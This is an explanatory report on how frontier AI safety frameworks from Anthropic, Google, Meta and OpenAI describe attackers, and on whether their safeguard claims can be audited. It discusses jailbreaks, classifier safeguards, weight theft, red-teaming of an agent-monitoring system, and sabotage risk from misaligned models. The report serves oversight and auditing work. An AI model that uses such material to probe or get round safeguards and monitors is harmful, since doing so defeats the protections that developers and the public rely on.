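# Undefined attacker terms in frontier AI safety frameworks and whether safeguard claims can be audited

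## What is an attacker label, and what does it do in a safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its most advanced models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more later joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks have different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI), and the companies revise them often.

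Developers began writing these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the developer must comply with its own framework, whether it has broken the law may depend on what a single phrase in that framework means.

Much of a typical framework consists of conditional promises, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls "if-then commitments". In the report's example, a developer promises to add security measures, controls on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Novices" is an attacker label here, meaning a word or phrase that names the people a safeguard must stop or a threshold is about. Other examples are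 "well-resourced team" and "persistent attacker".

### Thresholds and safeguards

The "if" half of the promise is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers usually also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable once those safeguards are in place, so crossing the threshold does not settle whether the developer may release the model.

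Most misuse thresholds depend on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a person. The amount of uplift depends on who that person is. A model that explains undergraduate chemistry clearly helps a school-leaver a good deal but a professional chemist hardly at all. Uplift also depends on the point of comparison, which varies between developers. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic measured against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta looked for outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models.

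The "then" half covers two kinds of protection. The first, deployment safeguards, stops users from misusing a model they can access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical developer. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. One classifier (a program that sorts text) screens each incoming request, and another examines the request and the answer together. The developer also checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, pays people who report working attacks, and retrains the model and classifiers on those attacks every 24 hours. Attackers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets past all these safeguards. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a domain.

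Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, from being stolen or altered. METR points out that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps control of the weights. Someone who steals a copy can run the model without classifiers or bans.

Misuse and weight theft involve different attackers. A misuser may need only a paid account and some patience, whereas a weight thief has to break into a company or bribe someone inside it. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which the company first activated in May 2025, so contains one standard for deployment and another for security. For weight theft, RAND, an American research institute, has set out five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC) and five matching "security levels" (SL). Google DeepMind refers to this scale in its own framework.

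### Three jobs for one kind of phrase

Imagine a developer whose framework contains these three sentences.

- **Threshold:** "We will strengthen our safeguards once a model gives untrained individuals substantial help in making a chemical weapon."
- **Bar:** "Our safeguards will withstand determined groups."
- **Exclusion:** "This standard does not cover the most capable state agencies."

The label "untrained individuals" in the threshold identifies who would gain the dangerous ability. The choice of label affects how early the stronger safeguards arrive, because a model has to supply nearly everything for a complete beginner to make a working weapon, while a trained chemist may need it only to fill one gap. The label "determined groups" in the bar identifies whom the safeguard must stop, and a stronger group makes a harder test. The exclusion takes some attackers out of scope, so the more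 people it covers, the fewer the safeguard has to stop.

A framework can reasonably exclude some attackers, because no defence stops everyone, and a developer who admits this is more candid than one who promises only "robust" protection. But there must be no gap between the attackers the developer promises to stop and those it excludes. In the invented framework, a hacking contractor working for a medium-sized government is perhaps more capable than a "determined group" and certainly less capable than one of "the most capable state agencies", so readers can't tell whether the developer has promised to stop it.

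The threshold and the bar can also involve different people, since the person who gains from a model need not be the person who defeats its safeguards. A novice can buy a jailbreak from someone skilled. Clymer and colleagues account for this by having their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. If a framework uses "novice" for both the threshold and the bar, and the developer tests safeguards only against novices working alone, the tests would miss bought jailbreaks.

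### The parts of a safeguard claim

In its full form, a safeguard claim is a statement that a named protection S holds against a named attacker A to a stated degree D, under conditions C, with evidence E. An invented claim about a chat service shows what each of these five parts might contain.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| S, protection | The classifiers that screen requests and answers |
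| A, attacker | One adult with no chemistry training, $5,000 and 100 hours |
| D, degree | Fewer than 1 in 20 such people get full answers to most of a fixed list of forbidden questions |
| C, conditions | An ordinary paid account, no help from inside the company, the model version on sale in March |
| E, evidence | Sixty testers who fit A tried, and none succeeded |

An outsider can check this claim, including the arithmetic. If 1 in 20 people of type A could succeed, the chance that sixty picked at random would all fail is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. Sixty failures are therefore fairly good evidence for D.

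If A is replaced with "a determined individual" and the rest of the claim stays the same, D no longer has a group of people to be a proportion of. The evidence is also weaker, because nobody can judge whether the sixty testers resemble the attacker. Even C becomes uncertain, since a determined individual might open thirty accounts or make friends with an employee.

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers and similar systems met this problem some years earlier. In that field, a threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". The claim about the chat service can fail in both ways. The developer could respond to every successful attack by saying that the attacker was more than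 a "determined individual", which would make the claim unfalsifiable. If the phrase instead covers anyone at all, a single break by a government laboratory is enough to falsify the claim.

Defining the attacker protects the developer as well as the public. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose designers claim it resists changes to an image up to a fixed size, measured in a specified way. An attack that uses a different measure may be useful research, they write, but it does not break the defence, because the designers never claimed to stop it. A developer that has not defined its attacker cannot convincingly argue that an attack falls outside its claim.

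A good label is based on a longer document called an adversary description, which sets out an attacker's goal, access, skill, money, time and tools. People use it to design and test a defence. For language models, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes a related but shorter list: the attacker's knowledge of the system, the constraints on the attack and the computing effort it takes. In the first of the five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and calls it valuable to add the threat actors and any assumptions.

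### What would count as a definition

An operational definition is precise enough that two competent reviewers would sort the same cases the same way. Suppose a locksmith claims that a door will keep out "a strong burglar". Two inspectors could disagree about whether almost any break-in disproves the claim, because one takes "strong" to mean muscular and the other takes it to mean experienced. If the locksmith instead claims that the door will keep out one person with hand tools for 30 minutes, the inspectors can test it with a crowbar and a stopwatch. They may still disagree about whether a cordless drill is a hand tool, but one more line in the definition would settle that.

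Clymer and colleagues come close to this standard. They define a novice as an individual with little to no experience relevant to the risk and less than $30,000 available, and they count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Reviewers could apply the money and time limits almost mechanically, but they might well disagree about whether someone who took one laboratory course ten years ago has "little to no experience."

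A precise definition can still describe the wrong attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede that the standard threat model in their field, which limits how far an attacker may alter each image, "does not perfectly match real-world threats". They still defend it, arguing that a well-defined model allows principled work and that a defence which fails the artificial test will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. Similarly, thirty minutes with hand tools is a checkable standard for the burglar, but somebody still has to find out whether local burglars bring power tools.

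### Vague, ambiguous or confidential

A label can be hard to check for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

A vague label has no clear boundary. People agree that "well-resourced" refers to money, staff and equipment, and that it excludes a student with a laptop and includes a large intelligence agency. But no particular budget separates attackers who qualify from those who don't. Setting a threshold solves this problem, even if the threshold is slightly arbitrary.

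An ambiguous label has several meanings, each of which may be clear. In the framework METR quotes, OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Clymer and colleagues use it to mean someone with little or no relevant experience. A second-year biology student probably fits the first meaning but not the second. Ambiguity can also come from a missing word. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a threshold for automating attacks on hardened targets, where the reader cannot tell whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. A tester who assumes a novice may conclude that a model falls short of the threshold, even though an expert could have gotten it to meet the threshold. The writer has to choose a meaning, because a more precise boundary for "novice" or "expert" would not resolve the ambiguity.

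When a label is confidential, the developer has defined it but withholds the definition from the public document. This can be reasonable. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and need not go to everyone involved, and it suggests publishing the justification in redacted form. The remedy is to let reviewers read the definition under a confidentiality agreement so that they can apply it.

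A member of the public who reads "sophisticated attacker" in a safety framework cannot tell whether the company has a detailed unpublished definition or has never discussed one, and it would be a mistake to assume either. A developer that has a written definition could easily remove much of the doubt by saying so and naming who has seen it.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People often use "audit" for any outside examination of a safeguard. Three activities should have separate names, because an undefined attacker label causes different problems for each.

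Testing means trying to defeat the safeguard. The usual method is red-teaming, in which skilled people, or AI systems, play the attacker. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such findings can be informative even when the attacker label is loose, because a vulnerability exists whoever finds it. Failure to find one is harder to interpret, because it supports a claim only about attackers no stronger than the testers. Clymer and colleagues therefore state explicitly, as a step in their argument, that red team members are, on average, more competent than the novices they stand in for. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* in February 2026 that it might one day have to stop misusers more sophisticated than its existing methods, such as paying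 outsiders for jailbreaks, could simulate. By October it had built an automated red-teaming system to go beyond those methods.

Reviewing means reading the developer's argument and judging whether the conclusion follows. The argument may be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build one for cyberattack abilities by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, in a similar way, as eight numbered claims. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in the same month as its red-teaming exercise. A reviewer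 can notice that an attacker is undefined and object, but may instead assume a meaning for "sophisticated" without noticing the gap, and find the argument sound on that reading.

Auditing means comparing what a company has done with a criterion and reporting whether it conforms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes an audit of a frontier developer as having two parts. Independent outsiders rigorously check what the company says about safety and security, and they assess its systems and practices against the standards that apply. For both, they need extensive, secure access to information the company has not published. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks yet existed.

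An undefined attacker label is a bigger problem for an audit than for testing or review, because the label is part of the audit criterion. A tester can still report what broke, and a reviewer can still ask for a better argument, but an auditor must give a yes-or-no answer on whether the safeguard stops the attacker named in the framework. If the framework doesn't define that attacker, the auditor must either decline to answer or write the definition themselves.

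## Which attacker terms do current frameworks use, and how far do they define them?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all published new framework text between April and July 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 on April 7. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on April 17, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8.

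OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On releasing it, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. By August the company was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the 2025 wording may change.

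An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance with the California law would therefore start from the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and addresses legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents.

### From an adjective to a test

Attacker labels differ in how much they leave the reader to fill in. An invented label, "a well-funded attacker", could appear in a framework in any of five forms, from the least definite to the most:

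- Bare adjective: "a well-funded attacker".
- Example: "a well-funded attacker, such as a criminal gang with $1 million".
- List of actor types: "criminal gangs and private companies, but not governments".
- Resource bound: "anyone who spends up to $1 million and six months".
- Test procedure: "ten professional testers share $1 million and six months, and a written rule decides whether they succeeded".

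Only a resource bound or a test procedure reliably gives an operational definition, though a short list of attacker types may do so when the types are clear-cut. An example covers only one case. If the example is a gang with $1 million, a reader still can't tell whether a gang with $300,000 counts. A list of types identifies who is included but not how strong they are, and it can be ambiguous about people who fit two types, such as a private company that hacks for a government. A resource bound specifies how strong the attacker is, and a test procedure also gives the auditor steps to follow.

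The scale measures how definite a label is, not how strong the attacker is. For example, "anyone who spends up to $50 and one afternoon" is a resource bound, but a safeguard that stops only such people offers almost no protection.

The main terms in the four companies' frameworks fall on the scale as follows, with the job each one does: threshold, bar or exclusion.

| Company | Term | Job | Degree of definition |
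|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Threshold | Example (undergraduate science or engineering degrees) |
| Anthropic | "well-resourced team" | Threshold | Example (millions of dollars, recent PhDs) |
| Anthropic | "individual users and relatively small teams" | Bar | Bare adjective |
| Anthropic | "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" | Bar | Bare adjective, with a rough reference to RAND's SL4 |
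| Anthropic | "insiders with maximal levels of access" | Bar | List of types, up to the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Actors bound by a "credible" safety regime | Exclusion | Bare adjective |
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors" | Threshold | Bare adjective |
| Google | "well-resourced non-state external actors" | Bar | Bare adjective, with a reference to RAND's SL2 |
| Google | "well-resourced state actors" | Exclusion, by implication | Bare adjective |
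| Meta | "low or moderate skill actors" | Threshold | Bare adjective |
| Meta | "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | Threshold | Bare adjective |
| Meta | "competent, incentivized adversaries" | Bar | List of types, by kind of access |
| OpenAI | "novice actors" | Threshold | A single type, described in a phrase |
| OpenAI | "small organizations" | Threshold | Bare adjective |
| OpenAI | "external and internal adversaries" | Bar | Covers everyone |

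None of these terms comes with a resource bound or a test procedure.

### Who gains from the model

In both documents, OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background, which is the shortest of the definitions. A model crosses the threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives such people meaningful help in creating a known threat. The definition covers education but not money, time or the number of people working together. Even on education, reviewers might well disagree about whether a brewer, who knows a good deal about growing microorganisms, is a novice. The next threshold up refers to "an expert", which OpenAI does not define.

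Anthropic has a similar threshold for known types of weapon and gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as its example of a basic technical background. A civil engineer clearly counts because Anthropic does not require the background to be relevant, whereas under OpenAI's wording a civil engineer counts only if civil engineering is relevant to biology.

Google's threshold concerns "low to medium resourced actors", a term that does not appear in the glossary the company added in April. The closest Google comes to a definition is in the reasoning beside the threshold, where it argues that these actors are unlikely to be as dangerous a threat to model weights as the groups RAND classes as OC3. This implies a rough upper limit on their ability to steal weights, which is what RAND's classes measure, but the threshold concerns their ability to make weapons.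 A rich sect with a good laboratory and no hackers would rank below OC3, yet few people would call it low-resourced.

Meta describes attackers by both skill and resources. In its chemical and biological scenarios, "small cells" with low or moderate skill acquire known medium-impact weapons, a "well-resourced group" of highly skilled people produces high-impact ones, and a group with "extensive resources" develops something new. The company defines fourteen terms in an appendix, including "threat scenarios" and "substantially contribute", but none of them is a type of attacker.

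Meta's skill terms become slightly clearer from the abilities it lists beside each scenario, which the model would have to supply. For the small cells, these include graduate-level knowledge and PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, so low and moderate skill presumably fall short of that. But Meta also lists PhD-level knowledge in relevant specialties as something a model might supply to the high-skilled group. High skill therefore does not seem to require a doctorate in the field, which makes it hard to tell where moderate skill ends. Meta says it has left out the full details of its scenarios for now while it weighs transparency against security, so it may have fuller descriptions of these people that it has not published.

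Frameworks often do not specify who would receive a model's help with cyberattacks. Google sets its cyber threshold at sufficient help with high-impact attacks, without saying who receives the help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warned about this omission. Meta avoids the problem in one scenario by describing the task instead of the attacker. In that scenario, the model finds and exploits flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more on average. This is easier to check than a label for the attacker, because someone can time a team of experts.

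OpenAI's two documents differ on whether the attacker's size matters. In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" cyber threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, whoever is attacking. The 2026 Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same words for its second tier but adds that the help must go to "small organizations". A model that greatly helps a hacking unit of 2,000 people but does little for a gang of eight would cross the 2025 threshold and arguably miss the 2026 one. OpenAI probably did not intend this difference, since it presents the newer document as an application of the older one, but an auditor would have to apply the text as written.

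### How one threshold changed between versions

Anthropic has twice changed its term for the attackers in its more advanced weapons threshold in just over a year. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, instead gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of who might gain. Version 3.1 (April 2) kept that sentence, but Anthropic rewrote the threshold in version 3.3 (May 26) to refer to a "well-resourced team".

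In a footnote to the new label, Anthropic gives an example of such a team: a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. This is the only attacker term in the four companies' frameworks with a sum of money attached, and it improves on the earlier wording because a tester could hire a team like that. But the example sets no minimum or maximum, number of people or length of time, so a reader cannot tell whether $800,000 would be enough. Anthropic adds that it has in mind teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors", which leaves unclear who those actors are.

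It is also unclear whether Anthropic changed the attacker it has in mind or only the adjective. "Well-resourced" sounds stronger than "moderately resourced", but a program with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs is a good example of a moderately resourced, expert-backed team.

Other parts of the threshold moved at the same time, which makes the effect of the label harder to isolate:

- The harm fell from "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19 to comparable with COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to cross.
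- The required help rose from significant assistance to replacing a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, which makes it harder to cross.
- Anthropic now specifies the comparison, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

In its version history, Anthropic (2026) explained in one line that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" and did not mention the label.

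No one has clarified "well-resourced" the way Anthropic clarified another term in the same policy, its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 set that threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning and added a worked example. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

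### Whom the safeguards must stop

Anthropic's policy is worded more loosely where it sets the standard safeguards must meet. The attackers a safeguard should withstand appear mainly in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. In the column on its own plans for weapons risks, Anthropic instead promises classifiers "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers, the programs it built to block jailbreaks. An auditor could check this without knowing who the attacker is, by running the same attacks against the old and new versions. The result would show whether protection had weakened, but not whether the original protection was good enough, or against which attackers.

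For the advanced weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or cause catastrophe with stolen weights. This phrase has no footnote and has not changed since version 3.0. Until May, the threshold used "moderately resourced", so readers could see that it described different actors from the recommendation. Now both use "well-resourced", and readers could easily apply the threshold's footnote about millions of dollars to both.

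Other parts of the policy suggest this would be a mistake. Anthropic says the bar would probably mean security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the second-highest of five levels. It also repeats the phrase under its threshold for automated research, when explaining how to stop users "backed by top-tier states". An auditor who followed the footnote would hire some biologists and give them a few million dollars, while one who followed the passage on automated research would have to imagine an attack by a national intelligence agency. Both could defend their choice from the text, and they might well reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

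This ambiguity matters more than it would have under Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic no longer lists the controls it would need for future, more capable models. It prefers to specify the sort of argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address". Without that list, an auditor depends more on the terms used for those actors.

For its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+, which is RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) plus extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Readers can look up which attackers RAND designed SL2 to stop. But in a footnote, Google adopts only RAND's goals and principles, not its benchmarks, which are the concrete measures. It quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. That is a fair reading of RAND, but it gives an auditor only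 a goal to assess Google against, without a list of specific measures to check.

The "plus" is Google's own addition, so RAND's report doesn't define it. Google says it "may include" measures such as background checks, round-the-clock incident response and red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries. These adversaries include advanced persistent threat groups, which are hackers who keep secret access to a network for a long time. Many such groups work for governments, so Google's testers may be imitating stronger attackers than the "non-state" ones in its bar. If so, the test is stricter than the promise, which is safer than the reverse. For deployment safeguards, Google refers only to "threat actors".

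When Meta tests safeguards, it assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" and defines them by their access to the model, which depends on how Meta releases it. If users can reach the model only through Meta's own services, the adversary can send it any input and use the best known jailbreaks, including automated ones. If Meta releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, the adversary can also retrain it. A tester therefore knows which tools are allowed, but the definition doesn't specify the adversary's money, time or scale. A student working for a weekend and a company running a thousand automated attacks for a year could both fit it with the same kind of access.

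Meta also comes closest to specifying a test procedure. It sets illustrative pass marks for a refusal benchmark on biological weapons under a "typical adversarial attack portfolio", in effect using a list of attacks to define the attacker. The framework does not define "typical", but Meta promises to list and justify the attacks in the report it publishes with each model, so readers could judge the choice afterwards.

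In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model. A group of company leaders reviews and approves these threat models. The quoted phrase suggests that OpenAI has a fuller description of the attacker, which an outside reviewer could reasonably ask to see.

OpenAI's possible tests of safeguards also include red-teaming that identifies "success per resources", a measure that would make the label less important. Suppose testers got nothing useful after 10 hours, partial answers after 100, and a universal jailbreak after 1,000. Readers worried about someone with a free weekend would look at the first figure, and readers worried about a funded team would look at the last, without having to agree on what "determined" means. However, OpenAI gives no target figures and describes the list as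 illustrative.

The two OpenAI documents barely describe who might steal model weights. The Preparedness Framework calls for protection against "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone. The security section of the Frontier Governance Framework discusses insiders, meaning employees and contractors, but names no outside attacker. It relies on recognised standards, including ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, two common outside checks on how a company manages information security. An auditor can easily confirm that a certificate is valid, but this does not show whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights, and OpenAI does not claim that it does.

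### Who is left out

Anthropic has the most unusual exclusion. Under its automated-research threshold, security should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a "credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies or countries inside such a regime need not count as threats to each other's model weights. A rival laboratory could therefore drop out of scope by joining the regime, even if its ability to attack had not changed. Anthropic does not say what makes a regime credible or who would decide.

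The same passage is unusually clear that the attackers in scope include malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 security standard, by contrast, excluded sophisticated insiders.

Google does not state outright which attackers it excludes, so readers have to infer this from its reasoning. For cyber, Google accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists attacks, but it concludes that security above Level 2+ is probably not worth the harm to innovation. This suggests that the recommended level is not meant to stop those states. Google does include insiders who might steal a model, since Level 2+ has measures against them. For insiders who might misuse a model, it judges that its ordinary background checks and access restrictions are adequate.

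It is also unclear whether Level 2+ covers hacking companies that work for governments. Level 2+ should stop such a company if it counts as a non-state actor, but probably need not if it counts as an arm of the state.

Meta says it considers both state and non-state actors in its scenarios, and neither Meta nor OpenAI names any attacker that its security measures need not stop. The lack of exclusions probably doesn't make their approach stricter than Google's. Read literally, it commits them to stopping every attacker. An auditor would have to guess where the real limit lies, whereas Google at least states one that readers can dispute.

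### Do equal words mean equal attackers?

Frameworks define attacker terms slightly more precisely in thresholds than in safeguard bars or exclusions. The only sum of money, the only degree requirement and OpenAI's definition of a novice all describe people who would gain from a model. Meta's account of access is the best definition on the safeguard side, and the exclusions are mostly implied. Auditors need the most precise definitions in the safeguard bar, because they are checking whether a protection holds against the attacker described there.

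The companies do use numbers for other things. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An auditor could apply either threshold without agreeing with it.

Companies can use similar terms for different attackers. Three invented cases, sorted by each company's terms for chemical and biological weapons, show how much the labels differ.

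| Invented case | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics graduate, alone, $2,000 | Basic technical background | Low-resourced | Low or moderate skill, though not a "cell" | Novice only if physics is relevant |
| Virologist with a doctorate, alone, $2,000 | More than a basic background | Low-resourced | High-skilled, but fits no scenario | Expert |
| Ten people, $5 million, two recent PhDs in biology | Well-resourced team, on most readings | Medium-resourced or above | Probably a well-resourced group | Probably expert |

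Google groups the physicist with the virologist because its label is based on resources, while OpenAI separates them by training. None of Meta's published scenarios fits the virologist, who is too skilled for the one about small cells and, working alone with little money, doesn't fit the one about a well-resourced group. This may be an oversight, or Meta may cover such people in details it has not released.

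"Well-resourced" is the most widely shared term, and its meaning varies the most. In Anthropic's threshold, it can mean having a few million dollars and some recent graduates. In Google's bar, it describes private groups that might break into one of the world's largest technology companies, which would probably take more resources. In Meta's scenario, it describes people who can buy equipment and scale up production of a chemical or biological agent. Only Anthropic gives a figure, and nothing suggests that the other two companies had the same one in mind.

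The frameworks also measure uplift from different baselines, so their thresholds would differ even if they used the same attacker label. For weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's is the best AI models of 2023. A model that only matched the best 2023 systems would give the team Anthropic describes no uplift by Anthropic's measure, but might give it a little by Google's.

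## How can an undefined attacker change the result of an audit?

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the main international rules for auditing things other than accounts, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. It requires auditors to have suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks for evaluating whatever is being audited. The choice of benchmark can decide the result. In the board's example, one person might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints a company resolved and another by repeat purchases. The same company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

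### What makes a criterion suitable

IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. The table applies them to an invented promise that a developer's safeguards "withstand persistent attackers".

| Characteristic | What it means | Does the promise have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make decisions | Partly. Readers care about persistent attackers, but a pass would not tell them how much effort the safeguards survive |
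| Completeness | The criterion omits nothing that could reasonably change those decisions | No. It omits hours, skill, money and the number of people |
| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | No. One may assume a weekend and another a year |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Doubtful. The word favours nobody, but the developer usually gets to interpret it |
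| Understandability | Readers can understand the result | Doubtful. Everyone knows the word, but they picture different people |

Undefined attacker terms fail most clearly on reliability. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, describes reliability as consistency between "similarly qualified practitioners", which is very close to the test for an operational definition. Neither ICAEW nor IAASB demands perfect agreement, so "one person working alone for up to 100 hours" would probably pass, even if auditors sometimes argued about whether someone who took advice from a friend was working alone. But IAASB specifically rules out "vague descriptions of expectations".

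An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable before starting must raise the problem with the client. If it can't be fixed, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it. Work done under that legal requirement can't be described as following ISAE 3000. An auditor who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. Offering a weaker form of assurance doesn't solve the problem, because the criteria must pass the same suitability test.

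The IAASB allows an auditor to report on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for it. For example, an auditor could confirm that a developer's classifiers screened every request in March, and make clear that this conclusion doesn't cover whether the classifiers would stop a persistent attacker.

Showing the auditor a confidential definition solves only part of the problem, because the report's intended readers also need access to the criteria. A regulator who had seen the definition could rely on the report, but the general public could not.

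California's Senate Bill 53 obliges a developer to follow its own framework, but that is a weak argument for treating the framework's attacker labels as suitable audit criteria. IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something suggests otherwise, and the legislature did not write the labels. They look more like criteria a company has designed for itself, which IAASB rejects if they would lead to a misleading report.

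*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a claim is verifiable only if it is precise enough to be falsifiable, and that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from public information. One typical claim it lists, that a developer's cloud services "are secure", doesn't specify whom they are secure against.

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as an instrument that measures catastrophic risk and gives an AI Safety Level as its reading. Such an instrument needs validity (it measures the right thing) and reliability (different evaluators get consistent readings). Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but both tests apply to any attacker label.

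Other researchers have looked at frameworks in general. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) warns that two people can read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the developer promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. None of these works measured how often auditors would disagree about a real safeguard, but a simple calculation shows how much one word could change an audit's result.

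### One test, three results

Suppose a developer promises that a persistent attacker is "unlikely" to find a universal jailbreak. To keep the focus on the attacker, suppose everyone agrees that "unlikely" means a chance below 10 per cent. Testers spend 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none. Both numbers are invented.

The first step is to work out how high the success rate could be, given that the testers found nothing. If testers succeed at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of 3,000 hours without a success is exp(−3,000r). A higher r makes this result less likely, and the usual cut-off is the rate at which it would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Solving exp(−3,000r) = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound of r ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.001 per hour.

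The second step applies this rate to an attacker who spends t hours, which gives a success probability of at most 1 − exp(−0.001t). The last column shows the corresponding number of successes expected if 1,000 such attackers try.

| Hours a "persistent" attacker spends | Chance of success, at most | Expected successes among 1,000 attackers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 20 |
| 200 | 18% | 181 |
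| 2,000 | 86% | 865 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. The safeguard may be perfect, but the test can't rule out an 86 per cent chance that an attacker with 2,000 hours would succeed.

An auditor who takes "persistent" to mean 20 hours would therefore pass the developer, while one who takes it to mean 200 or 2,000 hours would have to report that the developer hasn't shown what it promised. A much smaller disagreement could also change the result, because the dividing line is at about 105 hours. An auditor who assumed two 40-hour weeks would get a limit of 7.7 per cent and pass the developer, while one who assumed three weeks would get 11.3 per cent and not pass it.

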